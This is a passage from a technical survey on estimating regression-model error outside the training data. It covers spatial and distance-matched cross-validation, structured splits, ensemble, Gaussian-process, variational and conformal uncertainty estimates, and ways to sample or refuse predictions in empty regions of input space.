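Holding out extreme target values suits a model meant to find a record, such as the strongest alloy. BOOM showed that such a split can reveal failures that a random one misses. But a point with an extreme target may have ordinary inputs, and selecting points by target can make even a perfect forecast look biased. Ranking the candidates correctly may also matter more than keeping the errors small. *Extrapolation Is Not the Same as Interpolation* trains tree ensembles and support vector machines to predict the difference between two drugs' activities, then uses the predictions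 to rank the candidates.

Software makes most of these splits easy to try. *Extrapolation and Interpolation in Machine Learning Modeling with Fast Food and astartes* introduces a Python package with both interpolation and extrapolation splits, and plots how each one divides the same data.

### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Map-makers disagree about whether to hold out blocks for validation. Roberts and colleagues, in a 2017 paper on cross-validation strategies, and Ploton and colleagues argue against random splits. Places close together tend to have similar values, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation. A validation point next to a training point is therefore not independent evidence, because a model can score well there by reproducing its neighbour's value. A random split also cannot reveal overfitting to local patterns, since the validation points share those patterns.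 The remedy is to separate the training and validation sets by more than the range of the autocorrelation, which is the distance beyond which measurements are no more alike than those much farther apart.

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues argued the opposite in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They define a map's accuracy as an average over all its cells, including those close to training points. If someone draws cells at random from the whole map and measures them, the average squared error on those cells is an unbiased estimate of that accuracy, whether or not neighbouring cells are alike. The sample should include some cells near training points because the map does too.

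Spatial cross-validation tests the model only far from its training points. Wadoux and colleagues write that it has two conflicting aims, which are to keep validation points far enough from the training points to be independent and to avoid making the model extrapolate.

They tested this on a map of forest biomass covering 928 by 1,642 km of the Amazon basin. They treated the map as the truth and drew 500 training cells from it, either on a regular grid, at random or in clusters. After training a random forest, they compared each method's estimate of the RMSE with the actual RMSE over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times.

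Random cross-validation gave nearly unbiased error estimates for the grid and random samples but underestimated the error for the clustered ones. Holding out spatial blocks overestimated the error. Testing one cell at a time, with all training cells within 350 km of it removed, greatly overestimated the error in every case. A separate random sample of 500 cells gave unbiased estimates that varied little.

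The 350 km radius did so badly because it required predictions at more than ten times the usual distance from the training data. With 500 training cells scattered at random over 1.5 million square kilometres, a typical cell is about 28 km from the nearest training cell. For a cell near the centre of the map, the test also removed about a quarter of the training data.

Both sides find that random cross-validation is too optimistic for clustered samples. They differ mainly on what the score should measure. It is reasonable to estimate either the error on one particular map or the error in a region without samples, but no single split estimates both. Wadoux and colleagues reasonably object that Ploton and colleagues used a spatial split to judge a map, because the central African map had dense samples in places and its users would benefit from them there.

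The random sample that Wadoux and colleagues recommend is often impossible to collect for a map, because people cannot reach every place. It is more practical for a network that replaces a simulation, because the engineer can draw inputs from the query distribution, run the simulation on them and score the network on the results. If some of these runs fail to converge, the sample no longer represents all the queries, and the missing ones may be the hardest to predict.

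### Folds matched to the distances met in use

If the builder cannot collect such a sample, the next best option is to make cross-validation about as difficult as the real task. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, do this with k-fold nearest-neighbour distance matching, or kNNDM. The method compares two curves. G_query(r) is the share of queries that have a training point within distance r. G_fold(r) is the share of held-out points that have a training point from another fold within distance r. The mismatch is again the Wasserstein statistic, the area between the curves,

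W = ∫ |G_fold(r) − G_query(r)| dr,

and the algorithm looks for the folds that make W smallest:

1. Take the training points, a sample of the queries and the number of folds, k.
2. Test whether the training points are closer to one another than the queries are to them. If there is no significant evidence of this, use random folds and stop.
3. Otherwise, group the N training points into q clusters, and repeat this for up to 100 values of q between k and N.
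4. For each q, merge the clusters into k folds, placing neighbouring clusters in different folds where possible.
5. Compute W for each set of folds and keep the set with the lowest value.

The algorithm searches a range of splits by varying the number of clusters. The range runs from a few clusters, where each fold is a large block whose points are far from the training data, to as many clusters as points, where the folds are scattered almost as in a random split.

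Linnenbrink and colleagues tested kNNDM on a simulated response to climate across the Iberian Peninsula. They trained random forests on 100 locations arranged in one of five patterns, from regular to strongly clustered, and repeated each pattern 100 times. kNNDM estimated the prediction error reasonably accurately for all five patterns. Random folds underestimated the error for clustered locations, while a standard spatial split usually overestimated the error.

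Across many candidate folds, W explained 66% of the variation in how far the estimated RMSE was from the true RMSE. In a second test, on forest biomass across Europe, it explained only 28%, and kNNDM underestimated the error when the samples were strongly clustered. Matching distances on a map evidently leaves out other things that affect the error.

Linnenbrink and colleagues also recommend at least ten folds for evenly spread data and four or five for strongly clustered data. Two folds can give the lowest W for clustered data but overstate the error, probably because each model loses so much of its training data. The builder should calculate one RMSE from all the held-out predictions, because the folds can differ in size and match the queries only as a set. Plotting the two curves is also worthwhile, since even the lowest W may be high.

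A later study, the 2026 review by Linnenbrink and colleagues, put the three kinds of folds side by side. It reused the Amazon biomass map and the 28 predictors of Wadoux and colleagues, with four sampling designs:

- random points over the whole map;
- a biased sample that missed some areas;
- clustered points;
- points from one region only, with predictions for another.

They drew each sample 100 times, trained a random forest and compared the estimated RMSE with the true one. Random folds worked well for the random points but underestimated the error for clustered ones, while blocks overestimated the error for random points. The blocks' held-out points were too far from the training data in every design except the last. Matched folds gave estimates close to the true error in the first three designs.

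In the last design, all three methods underestimated the error. Blocks and matched folds both reproduced the distances better than random folds did, but the new region also had combinations of predictors that the training region lacked, and no split of the training region could create them. When Linnenbrink and colleagues counted only the predictions inside the area of applicability, the estimates were closer to the true errors.

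These tests all used random forests, so matched folds could overstate accuracy even more for networks under full extrapolation. The tests also matched distances on a map, but for a regressor with physical inputs, the relevant distances are between inputs or learned features. The 2024 paper describes an experimental version for such distances that nobody had yet tested in simulations. The current R function, which Milà and Linnenbrink document in *knndm*, lets users choose the space in which it matches distances and also handles categorical inputs.

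Two other limits apply to any set of inputs. The builder must know the queries before training and make a new estimate if they change. kNNDM also ignores direction, which is a serious problem in the engineer's square.

### What a split can test in the engineer's square

The engineer wants to know the error at the gap query, (0.5, 0.5), and at the corner query, (0.9, 0.1). Here are four ways to hold out some of the 10,000 runs, with the distances from the held-out runs to the training runs:

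| Held-out runs | Number | Distance to nearest training run | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random fifth | 2,000 | about 0.003 on average | All |
| A strip, with input sum from 0.4 to 0.6 | 1,250 | up to 0.07 | Along the band |
| Everything with input sum above 1.1 | 5,000 | 0.14 to 0.78 | Along the band |
| Both edges, where the inputs differ by more than 0.1 | about 4,700 | up to 0.07 | Across the band |

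The strip imitates the gap well because it has the same width and shape, with training runs on both sides. Its middle point, (0.25, 0.25), is 0.07 from the nearest training runs, as is the gap query. The engineer can repeat the test with other strips of the same width, such as those with sums from 1.2 to 1.4 and from 1.6 to 1.8. If the errors in all the strips are similar, the error in the gap is probably similar too, unless the function behaves unusually there, for example by peaking.

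Suppose the mean squared error is 9 on the strips and 1 on the random fifth. If the queries are spread evenly over the band and the gap, eight ninths of them fall in the band. The expected mean squared error in use is then (8 × 1 + 1 × 9)/9, or about 1.9, and the RMSE is about 1.4. Combining the random and structured splits adds an estimate of the error in the gap, which the random score leaves out.

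For the corner query at (0.9, 0.1), however, holding out every run with a sum above 1.1 is not a suitable test. The held-out runs are on average as far from the nearest training run as the query is (0.43), but the two inputs are nearly equal in all of them, as in the earlier test that held out each half of the band. If the network that predicts x₁x₂ from the sum of the inputs alone has learned the right curve, its error is at most 0.01 on every held-out run, even those 0.78 from the nearest training run, but 0.16 at the corner query.

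Holding out both edges tests predictions in the right direction, but over too short a distance. The same network would be off by at most 0.0025 on the training runs and by up to 0.01 on the held-out ones. This fourfold increase over such a short distance is a useful warning that the difference between the inputs affects the output, but it does not give the error at 0.43. The engineer could train on one side of the band and test on the other, but the whole band is only 0.28 wide, so no split of these runs can test a prediction as far across the band as the corner query.

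Distance-matching software would not detect this. Even if kNNDM found folds that reproduced the distances of queries spread over the whole square, every held-out run would still be in the band. A low W is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a good test. The engineer should also check that the held-out runs differ from the training runs in the same inputs, or combinations of inputs, as the queries do.

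### Choosing between models

Validating on a random split can lead to choosing the model that extrapolates worse, as in the test where a wrong frequency gave the lower error inside the training range. *Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks* (2026) describes a way to reduce this risk. Its models predict how long a plasma in a tokamak, a doughnut-shaped fusion device, retains its energy. The final test set lies beyond a boundary in the space of operating conditions.

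To catch models that fit well overall but deteriorate towards that boundary, the researchers picked out an "inner-edge" subset of the training data, close to the boundary but not beyond it. They chose the settings with the lowest value of

score = error on random validation samples + 0.5 × error on the inner edge,

and fixed the weight of 0.5 in advance. Suppose one network has errors of 1.00 on the random samples and 3.0 on the inner edge, and another has errors of 1.05 and 1.6. The random split alone would select the first. Their combined scores are 2.50 and 1.85, so the new rule selects the second.

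Garcia and Naets (2025), in *Beyond Limits*, take a similar approach with leave-boundary-out, a split that holds out points at the boundary of the training data. A model's settings affect its errors more outside the training distribution than inside it, so validating on boundary points makes differences between candidates easier to see. They tested the split on artificial data and on four problems from mechanical, process and materials engineering. Compared with a typical split, it consistently led to models that extrapolated better, though they interpolated less accurately. Most of these models were also simpler.

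That trade's value depends on the query distribution. If 99% of queries fall among the data and no single error is very costly, the more accurate interpolator may be the better choice. Leave-boundary-out is also the wrong test for a gap, because a gap lies inside the boundary. With dozens of input variables, nearly every point is close to the boundary, so the held-out points may no longer differ much from the rest.

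A structured split does not always change the choice of model. Zhan and Datta (2023), in *Neural networks for geospatial data*, compared five methods for predicting fine-particle air pollution at 719 sites in the United States. They held out a sixth of the data in randomly chosen blocks and repeated this 100 times. A neural network and a random forest that both model spatial correlation had the lowest average errors. The ranking was mostly the same on other dates and with other ways of splitting the data. In such cases, a structured split still affects the size of the reported error.

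### Separate sets for tuning and testing

Once the builder has used a structured split to choose a model, it is no longer a fair test of that model. After comparing 50 networks on the same strip, the engineer will tend to pick one that happened to do well there, and its error on the strip will understate its error in the gap. Linnenbrink and colleagues therefore recommend a separate test set, which the builder should split off in the same way as the folds. A random test set would again measure the error in the wrong places, even if the tuning set were structured.

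The engineer could reserve the strip with sums from 0.4 to 0.6 for the final test and tune on strips in the upper half of the band. Tuning on a neighbouring strip, from 0.6 to 0.8, would be a mistake because removing both strips from training would leave a hole twice as wide as the gap, and the tuning would favour networks suited to a harder task. After choosing the settings, the engineer trains once more on all runs outside the reserved strip and tests the network on the runs inside it. The network for actual use can then train on all 10,000 runs.

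That last network is not the one that the engineer tested. This usually matters little in regions with data, but networks that differ only in their random starting weights can make different predictions in empty regions. Repeating the final test with several sets of starting weights and reporting the range of errors along with the average is therefore safer. With small data sets, reserving a test strip may leave too little data for training. Linnenbrink and colleagues then accept cross-validation for both purposes as a compromise, and the report should mention that the reported error is probably somewhat too low.

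### Reporting error against distance

A single score from a structured split describes the error at one mixture of distances from the training data, and few users will have exactly that mixture. A curve of error against distance is more useful. To make one, the builder holds out strips or blocks of several sizes, pools the predictions, sorts them by distance to the nearest training point and calculates the RMSE in each range of distances. Predictions from a random split cover the shortest distances. The builder should also report the number of held-out points in each range and the number of separate blocks they come from, because a thousand points from one block all test the same part of the function.

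A histogram of the queries' distances, placed under the curve, shows readers which part of the curve applies to them. Where direction matters, the builder should draw a separate curve for each direction. The engineer would have one curve along the band, up to a distance of 0.78, and another across it, which would stop at 0.07 if it came from the split that holds out both edges. If the queries were spread evenly over the square, about half of them, including (0.9, 0.1), would lie beyond the end of the second curve. The engineer should report the error for those queries as unmeasured rather than extend the curve.

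## Whether the model's own uncertainty gives warning

Many regressors can return an error bar with each prediction, but it does not widen reliably enough in empty regions to replace a distance score. Most methods do widen it in some of these regions, by an amount that depends on assumptions built into the method. A random split tests those assumptions only where there are data.

### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of networks whose training differs in some random way, such as in the starting weights or the sample of training points. The mean of their outputs is used as the prediction, and the standard deviation as the error bar. Training makes the outputs similar where data are dense, but they can differ where there are no data.

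The networks in an ensemble may still differ far too little outside the training data. Suppose five ReLU networks fit y = x² closely between 0 and 1 and then continue in straight lines with slopes of 1.9, 1.95, 2.0, 2.05 and 2.1. At x = 3 they predict 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. The true value is 9, so the ensemble's mean prediction is off by 4, or about 25 standard deviations. If errors were normally distributed with that standard deviation, an error of even five standard deviations would occur less than once in a million predictions.

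The spread measures how far the networks are from one another, but not the error they share. Here the shared error arises because all five networks use the same activation function and so continue in a straight line. Training 500 such networks would measure the spread more precisely, but their predictions would still be off by 4. The problem also gets worse with distance, because at a distance d beyond x = 1 the error is d² while the spread is only 0.079d. The true value is therefore within one spread of the prediction only up to about x = 1.08.

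Mixing architectures can give a better warning. Three networks that continue in the three common ways (a straight line, a plateau and a return to the mean) would predict about 5, 1 and 0.33 at x = 3. Their mean of 2.1 is a worse prediction, but their spread is 2.5, so the error is only 2.7 times the spread. Kumar's settlement networks, which predicted about 290 mm with ReLU units and 60 mm with saturating ones, would have given the same warning. But a mixture is not guaranteed to bracket the true value, and all three predictions here are below the true value of 9.

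Witman and Schindler checked ensemble spread on real materials data while testing their structured splits. For each held-out group, they trained several models on different parts of the remaining data. When they sorted the vacancy predictions into bins by spread, the average error in each bin was close to the spread. But for individual predictions the two were very weakly correlated, and some predictions with a small spread had very large errors. The random forest for work functions was overconfident even on average. Using its spread to predict individual errors gave a negative R² for every kind of split.

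As with distance scores, some of this scatter is due to chance. Candidates with large errors but a small spread are more worrying, because a search that avoids uncertain candidates would not avoid them.

### Ensembles pushed beyond their data

Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials*, followed the spread step by step out of the training data. An interatomic potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. The researchers trained theirs on 90% of a set of 4,788 arrangements of carbon atoms in diamond, graphite and graphene, and built ensembles of 100 members in four ways:

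- bootstrap, which trains each network on a resampled data set;
- dropout, which switches off a random selection of units for each member;
- random initialization, which varies the starting weights;
- snapshots, which saves one network at many moments of its training.

The energy errors on the randomly held-out 10% of the data were 6 to 9 meV per atom. The average spread was about as large as the average error, and the four methods differed little. The researchers then stretched and compressed perfect crystals by up to 10% and compared the predicted energies with quantum-mechanical calculations.

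For graphene and graphite near their natural spacing, the true energies were within one spread of the prediction. Under strong compression or stretching, the error grew faster than the spread. For diamond, most of the true energies were outside the error bars, and the predicted energy flattened under stretching when it should have risen. The training set included hundreds of diamond arrangements, but their atomic surroundings hardly overlapped with those in this test.

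Farther out, the spread levelled off or shrank while the error kept growing. Kurniawan and colleagues saw this with all four methods, though for graphene and graphite they had to change the spacing by up to 20% to see it. The spread also levelled off in some tests of SchNet, a graph network with a different design. A small spread can therefore mean either that a query is close to the data or that it is very far away.

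The cause is not settled. The main networks used tanh units, which saturate, and if every member's output levels off, so does the spread. The last layer's outputs were at their limits for strongly compressed graphene, but they were also at their limits near the natural spacing, where there were training data, so saturation cannot be the full explanation. Switching off a larger share of the units widened the error bars for stretched diamond, but at 80% the network could no longer learn the energy curve. There is no general rule for choosing the share, and tuning it on a random split would give little guidance about the error bars outside the data.

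### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. The builder chooses a kernel, which gives the assumed covariance between the function's values at any two inputs, and then updates the distribution with the data. The result is a mean and a variance for every query. A common kernel is

k(x, x′) = s² exp(−d²/2ℓ²),

where d is the distance between the inputs, s is the typical size of the function's variation and ℓ is the length scale over which it varies. After one noise-free observation at distance d from a query, the standard deviation at the query is

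s √[1 − exp(−d²/ℓ²)].

The error bar grows with distance from the runs, as it should, but how quickly it grows depends on ℓ. The corner query, (0.9, 0.1), is about 0.42 from the nearest run. If that were the only run, the standard deviation at the corner would be 0.99s for ℓ = 0.2 and 0.41s for ℓ = 1. More runs can only reduce it. Enough noise-free runs in the band would bring it close to zero, because functions under this kernel are so smooth that their values in any small patch determine their values everywhere else.

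Builders usually choose s and ℓ to fit the training data. As with the slope limit in the earlier example, values that fit the band may not fit the corners, and no run from the band can show whether they do.

The standard deviation also never exceeds s. In the y = x² example, suppose the builder sets the process's starting mean and s to the mean and standard deviation of the training targets, 0.33 and 0.30. If ℓ is short, the prediction at x = 3 is 0.33 ± 0.30. This is the widest error bar the model can give, but the true value, 9, is 29 standard deviations from the prediction.

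Gaussian processes do at least widen their error bars inside a gap, which some approximate methods for neural networks cannot do.

### Dropout and variational networks in a gap

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single set of values. Calculating the exact distribution is infeasible for most networks, so practitioners approximate it. Mean-field variational inference gives each weight its own independent normal distribution. Monte Carlo dropout switches off units at random during prediction and uses the spread of repeated predictions to estimate uncertainty.

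*'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Li et al., 2019) found that mean-field error bars between two clusters of data were about as narrow as those inside the clusters. Later that year, *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt et al., 2019) proved that this is unavoidable in some simple cases.

The proof for dropout is short. Take a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, and apply dropout to the hidden units but not to the inputs. The output of hidden unit i before dropout is a fixed function max(0, aᵢ(x)), where aᵢ is linear in x. Only the output weights wᵢ vary, and they vary independently, so their contributions to the variance add up:

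Var f(x) = Σ Var(wᵢ) · max(0, aᵢ(x))² + Var(b),

where b is the output bias. Along any line, each term in the sum is flat at zero on one side of a point and rises as a parabola on the other, or is constant. Every term is therefore convex, and so is the sum. A convex function cannot be higher between two points than it is at both of them. If the data run from 0 to 1 and from 5 to 6, the error bar at x = 3 cannot be wider than the wider of the error bars at 1 and 5. A better prior or longer training would not change this.

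For mean-field networks of the same shape, Foong and colleagues proved a looser limit that holds along certain lines, including those through the origin. If a query lies between two data points on a line through the origin and is closer to the origin than both, its variance is at most the sum of theirs. Centring the inputs, as is usual, moves the origin to (0.5, 0.5), so the gap in the engineer's square meets this condition. If the error bars at the two edges of the gap are equally wide, the one in the middle is at most about 1.4 times as wide.

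Independence between the weights makes the predicted uncertainty too low inside gaps in the data. For a network to vary inside a gap and still fit the data on both sides, a change in one weight must be offset by changes in others, which can't happen systematically when the weights vary independently.

With two or more hidden layers, both approximations can in theory produce error bars of any shape. In practice, Foong and colleagues found that the error bars between the clusters were often about a tenth as wide as those from an exact calculation for an infinitely wide network, and that adding layers did not help. Even when they started from weights that gave suitably wide error bars in the gap, further training narrowed them.

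*Liberty or Depth* (2020) presents a more optimistic view of deep networks. It includes an example in which the uncertainty of a mean-field network with three layers of 100 units clearly increases in a gap in the training data. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) reports the same example and adds that the increase is smaller than with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method used as a reference. The two positions are compatible because depth makes wider error bars possible but does not ensure that training finds them or that they are wide enough.

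The consequences can be serious when the error bars guide data collection. Foong and colleagues used 11,934 records from a ship's propulsion system, each with 14 inputs. They started each model with five records, then added 50 more one at a time, each time choosing the record for which the model's uncertainty was highest. The table compares the final RMSE with that of models given random records. A model that always predicts the mean would have an RMSE of about 1.

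| Method | Hidden layers | RMSE, least certain records | RMSE, random records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Gaussian process | 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field | 1 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Mean-field | 4 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 1 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| Dropout | 4 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

The Gaussian process is the infinitely wide version of the same network, so the problem comes from the approximations rather than the network itself. The one-layer mean-field network never selected any points from several clusters in the middle of the data, because its uncertainty estimates there were too low.

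### Random splits also flatter error bars

Researchers missed this weakness for years partly because they tested error bars on random splits. Foong and colleagues introduced "gap splits" of standard regression data sets in their earlier paper. For each input in turn, they sorted the records by that input, held out the middle third and trained on the rest. Mean-field networks were among the best methods on random splits, but on the gap splits of two data sets they made very large errors with narrow error bars.

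Only the linearized Laplace approximation, which dates from 1992, did well on the random splits and avoided such failures on the gap splits. It trains an ordinary network and then estimates how far the weights could move together without making the fit much worse. The error bar at a query depends on how much those joint movements would change the prediction there. The calculation includes the correlations between weights that mean-field networks leave out, but the computation required grows with the cube of the number of weights. A method in *Generalized Variational Inference in Function Spaces* (2022) places the distribution on functions instead of weights. Its error bars widen between two clusters of data, where those of mean-field and dropout networks stay narrow.

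Many comparisons still use random splits. Farris, Artrith and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification*, tested an ensemble of five small networks against two variational networks on 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide. The ensemble had a mean absolute error of 6 meV per atom, against 21 for each of the variational networks. Because the split was random, this result is useful for comparing the methods on queries that resemble the data, but it can't be used to rank them for an empty region.

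The same experiment also showed that calibration error, a popular score, can miss large, confident mistakes. It measures how often the truth falls inside the error bars, so a few misses hardly affect it, however large they are. When Farris and colleagues trained on only 20% of the data, a variational network called the radial network had the best calibration error, 0.05 against 0.20 for the ensemble. But its likelihood score was far worse than the others', because likelihood heavily penalizes confident mistakes and a few of the network's predictions had huge errors with narrow error bars.

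### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can put an interval around the output of any regressor without assuming anything about the shape of its errors. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, describe the common "split" version. For intervals that should contain the truth 90% of the time, the engineer would

1. train the network on 8,000 runs;
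2. calculate its absolute errors on the other 2,000, called the calibration set;
3. sort these errors and take the 1,801st smallest, because 0.9 × 2,001 rounds up to 1,801;
4. report every prediction plus or minus that value.

If a new query comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, its error is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 1,801.

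The guarantee is an average over the calibration distribution. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose statements are right for 95% of patients overall but could be wrong for every patient under 25. In the engineer's square, the network's RMSE was 1 in the band, 3 in the gap and 10 in the corners. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, the interval is about ±1.64 everywhere, and it contains the truth this often:

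| Region | Share of queries | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Band | 32% | 90% |
| Gap | 4% | 42% |
| Corners | 64% | 13% |
| Whole square | 100% | 39% |

A common refinement makes the interval's width proportional to the ensemble's spread at each query, with a multiplier chosen on the calibration set. The interval then widens wherever the spread does, but it can still be too narrow where the spread understates the error. For the five networks, the multiplier would have to be about 25 for the interval to reach the true value of x² at x = 3, and calibration points between 0 and 1 give no reason to choose one that large.

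Barber and colleagues restate a proof that no method can usefully guarantee 90% coverage at every input separately without assumptions about the data. If a method guarantees such coverage for every possible distribution, its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input, provided the inputs vary continuously. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the result in another form, in which the interval at any input x must include any given number y with a probability of at least 90%.

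The reasoning resembles the argument about two functions that agree wherever there are data. For any input x and any value y, however absurd, we can change the true outputs to y in a neighbourhood of x so small that the data set almost certainly has no point in it. The method receives the same data as before, but it must now cover y at x.

Weakening the guarantee does not help much. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least 10% of the population with intervals much shorter than those from an ordinary method set to 99.5%. Restricting the groups to simple shapes, such as all inputs within some distance of a point, makes the problem easier, and recent work such as *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) pursues relaxed goals of this kind. But even the full, unattainable guarantee would not apply to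 the engineer's corners, because it allows exceptions on any set of inputs that has zero probability under the data distribution, and an empty region is such a set.

If the query distribution is known, the builder can weight the calibration errors by the ratio of query density to data density, as in importance weighting. According to *KMM-CP* (2026), this restores average coverage for the queries under covariate shift, provided that none fall where the calibration distribution has zero probability.

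The intervals can become infinitely wide well before that point. For example, if two of the 2,000 calibration runs fall in the sparse region with 0.1% of the data and 20% of the queries, the calibration weights total about 2,000. A query in the region adds its own weight of 200, which the method must assign to an error that could be infinite. This is 9.1% of the new total, so a 90% interval is just finite, but a 95% interval is infinitely wide. In an empty region, the ratio itself is infinite and every interval covers all numbers. That correctly reflects the lack of data, but an estimated ratio is usually finite, so the builder gets a finite interval with no guarantee. *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) gives an error bound with a term that grows with the density ratio, so the bound gives no useful limit where the data and queries don't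 overlap.

### Recent tests on unfamiliar materials

Larger training sets might make error bars more dependable. Schmid, Setzer and Scheurer (2026) tested this in *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training*, using two existing potentials that cover a wide range of materials. They left the potentials unchanged and trained three kinds of estimator on the potentials' internal features: a measure of distance to the nearest training structures, a small network that predicts a variance, and a "shallow ensemble", in which several output layers share the same features. They then adjusted the size of the error bars with a conformal step.

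On test structures like those in training, the rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and actual error was 0.41 to 0.64 for the variance network and the shallow ensemble, and 0.20 to 0.26 for distance. Calibration was good, with a miscalibration area of at most 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 0.5.

Schmid and colleagues then tested the estimators on seven data sets on molecules that stick to surfaces, without giving them any examples from those sets. The rank correlation now ranged from below zero to 0.76, depending on the data set and the method. A negative value means that the more confident predictions tended to be less accurate. For some estimators, the average miscalibration area was above 0.35, so the conformal step had not kept them calibrated on the new data.

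Richer features and more training data helped. With the smaller potential and training set, the correlation was negative on three or four of the seven data sets, depending on the estimator. With the larger ones, it was negative on only one, which contained medium-sized organic molecules. Further training on examples from the hardest data sets made the correlations consistently positive, but this requires some data from the new region, so it isn't possible when the model's builder has none.

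### Using error bars together with a coverage check

Schultz and colleagues found that both predictions and error bars tend to become unreliable far from the training data, even after they rescaled the error bars to match the errors in ordinary cross-validation. For ensembles of neural networks on the diffusion data, they again compared groups of predictions with the naive model, now using the targets' standard deviation as its error bar. The networks' RMSE was lower than the targets' standard deviation in 47% of the groups, but their error bars were better calibrated than the naive model's in only 6%.

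Jacobs and colleagues therefore argue that a useful model needs accurate predictions, realistic error bars and a separate estimate of its domain. For predictions in the square, the engineer would check a distance score first. If the score is low, the error bar is a reasonable guide to the typical size of the error. If the score is high, the prediction is suspect even when the error bar is narrow, and a wide error bar is a further reason to distrust it.

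A structured split can show how accurate the error bars are at moderate distances. The engineer divides each error on the held-out strips by its error bar and takes the root mean square of these ratios, which should be about 1. If it is 3, the error bars in the gap are probably also about three times too narrow, and the engineer can widen them by that factor. The split gives no factor for (0.9, 0.1), because no held-out run lies as far across the band.

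## Acting on an empty region and reporting it

The engineer now knows that 68% of the queries fall where there are no runs, and that no split of the existing runs can measure the error in the corners. The engineer can simulate some cases there, stop using the network there, or rely on outside knowledge of the function. These options differ greatly in the effort they take, and a project may need more than one.

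### Collecting data

The engineer can use new runs to measure the error in an empty region before using them to reduce it. Suppose the engineer draws 100 inputs at random from the two corners, simulates them and scores the existing network on the results. If the RMSE is 10 and the errors are roughly normal around zero, the 95% confidence interval is about 8.8 to 11.6. That is precise enough to show that the network is useless there, and it takes only 1% as many runs as the original data set. The engineer can then add the new runs to the training set, but needs a fresh sample to test the retrained network.

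Reducing the error usually takes more runs, and their placement matters. Lacasa and colleagues recommend space-filling designs such as Latin hypercube sampling, which cuts each input's range into as many equal slices as there are runs and puts exactly one run in each slice. This rule can still leave corners empty. For example, ten runs at (0.05, 0.05), (0.15, 0.15) and so on up to (0.95, 0.95) satisfy it but all lie on the diagonal. A common remedy is to generate many such designs and keep the one whose closest pair of runs is farthest apart.

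With two inputs, filling the space takes few runs. If the engineer spreads 100 runs evenly over the gap and the corners, the average distance from a query there to the nearest run falls from about 0.18 to about 0.03. With 26 inputs, filling the space is infeasible, so new runs should go where queries are dense and data sparse. A simple method is to draw candidates from the query distribution and simulate only those beyond the distance threshold. In the square, about 94 of every 100 new runs would then land in the corners and six in the gap. This method neglects rare queries, including any for which an error would be dangerous.

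If new runs are too expensive, Lacasa and colleagues suggest data augmentation. For measurements with known uncertainty, this means drawing extra copies of a point from within its error bars. They concede that this does not necessarily improve coverage. In the engineer's case, slightly altered copies of runs from the band would leave both corners empty, and a random split would put near-duplicates in both the training and validation sets.

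### How far past the edge to sample

Runs just past the edge of the data are often easier to obtain than runs deep in an empty region, and they can show which of several continuations is wrong. Aguilar and colleagues analyse a strip of width δ beyond the edge of the training window. It contains m new points, whose outputs have independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. Let D be the root-mean-square difference between two candidate functions at those points. By Proposition 2, the best possible test on the strip identifies the right function with probability

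Φ(√m · D / 2σ).

This has the same form as their limit for tests inside the window, with D in place of ε, the largest root-mean-square difference allowed there. But D grows as the strip gets wider. Suppose that at any distance u past the edge the two functions differ by at least ru, where r is the rate at which they diverge. If the points cover the strip evenly, then

D² ≥ (1/δ) ∫₀^δ (ru)² du = r²δ²/3,

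so D is at least rδ/√3. Corollary 3 follows directly: the functions differ at least as much in the strip as in the window if

δ ≥ √3 · ε / r.

One of Aguilar and colleagues' test pairs is x² and 4^(x−1). These functions are equal at x = 1 and x = 2, and their root-mean-square difference between those points is about 0.19. At x = 2 their slopes are 4 and 5.55, and the difference between the slopes keeps growing beyond that, so r is 1.55. The strip must therefore be √3 × 0.19 / 1.55, or about 0.21, wide. With noise of 0.2, ten evenly spaced points between 2 and 2.21 identify the right function at least 93% of the time. Spreading the ten points out to 2.42 raises this to at least 99.8%.

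At the width in Corollary 3, a new point in the strip is at least as useful, on average, as another point inside the window. Doubling the width cuts the number of points needed for the same reliability to a quarter, so it helps to sample as far out as the simulation or the plant allows.

Aguilar and colleagues generated data from a sine function 300 times and chose among four models: one with sine and cosine inputs, two polynomials and one with the plain input. When they validated on a strip outside the training window, they chose the sine and cosine model every time. When they cross-validated inside the window, they chose it in 81.3% of trials and a polynomial in the rest. The difference persisted when they varied the noise from 0.001 to 1.

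The candidates in that experiment included the right answer, which a builder can't count on. A strip can eliminate a candidate, but the remaining one may still be inaccurate farther out. The corollary also requires a known r, so the builder must have specific rivals in mind. In practice, the engineer can fit two plausible models to the existing runs, find where their predictions disagree most, and simulate a case there. A single noise-free run at (0.9, 0.1) would reveal the error in the earlier network that predicts x₁x₂ from the sum of the inputs alone.

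### Refusing queries and falling back

The safest way to handle an empty region is to give no prediction. Lacasa and colleagues describe several "applicability layers" that could trigger a refusal, including range limits, the convex hull and a classifier trained to recognize inputs with large errors. The classifier can learn only from measured errors, and an empty region has none, so a distance threshold is a better trigger there.

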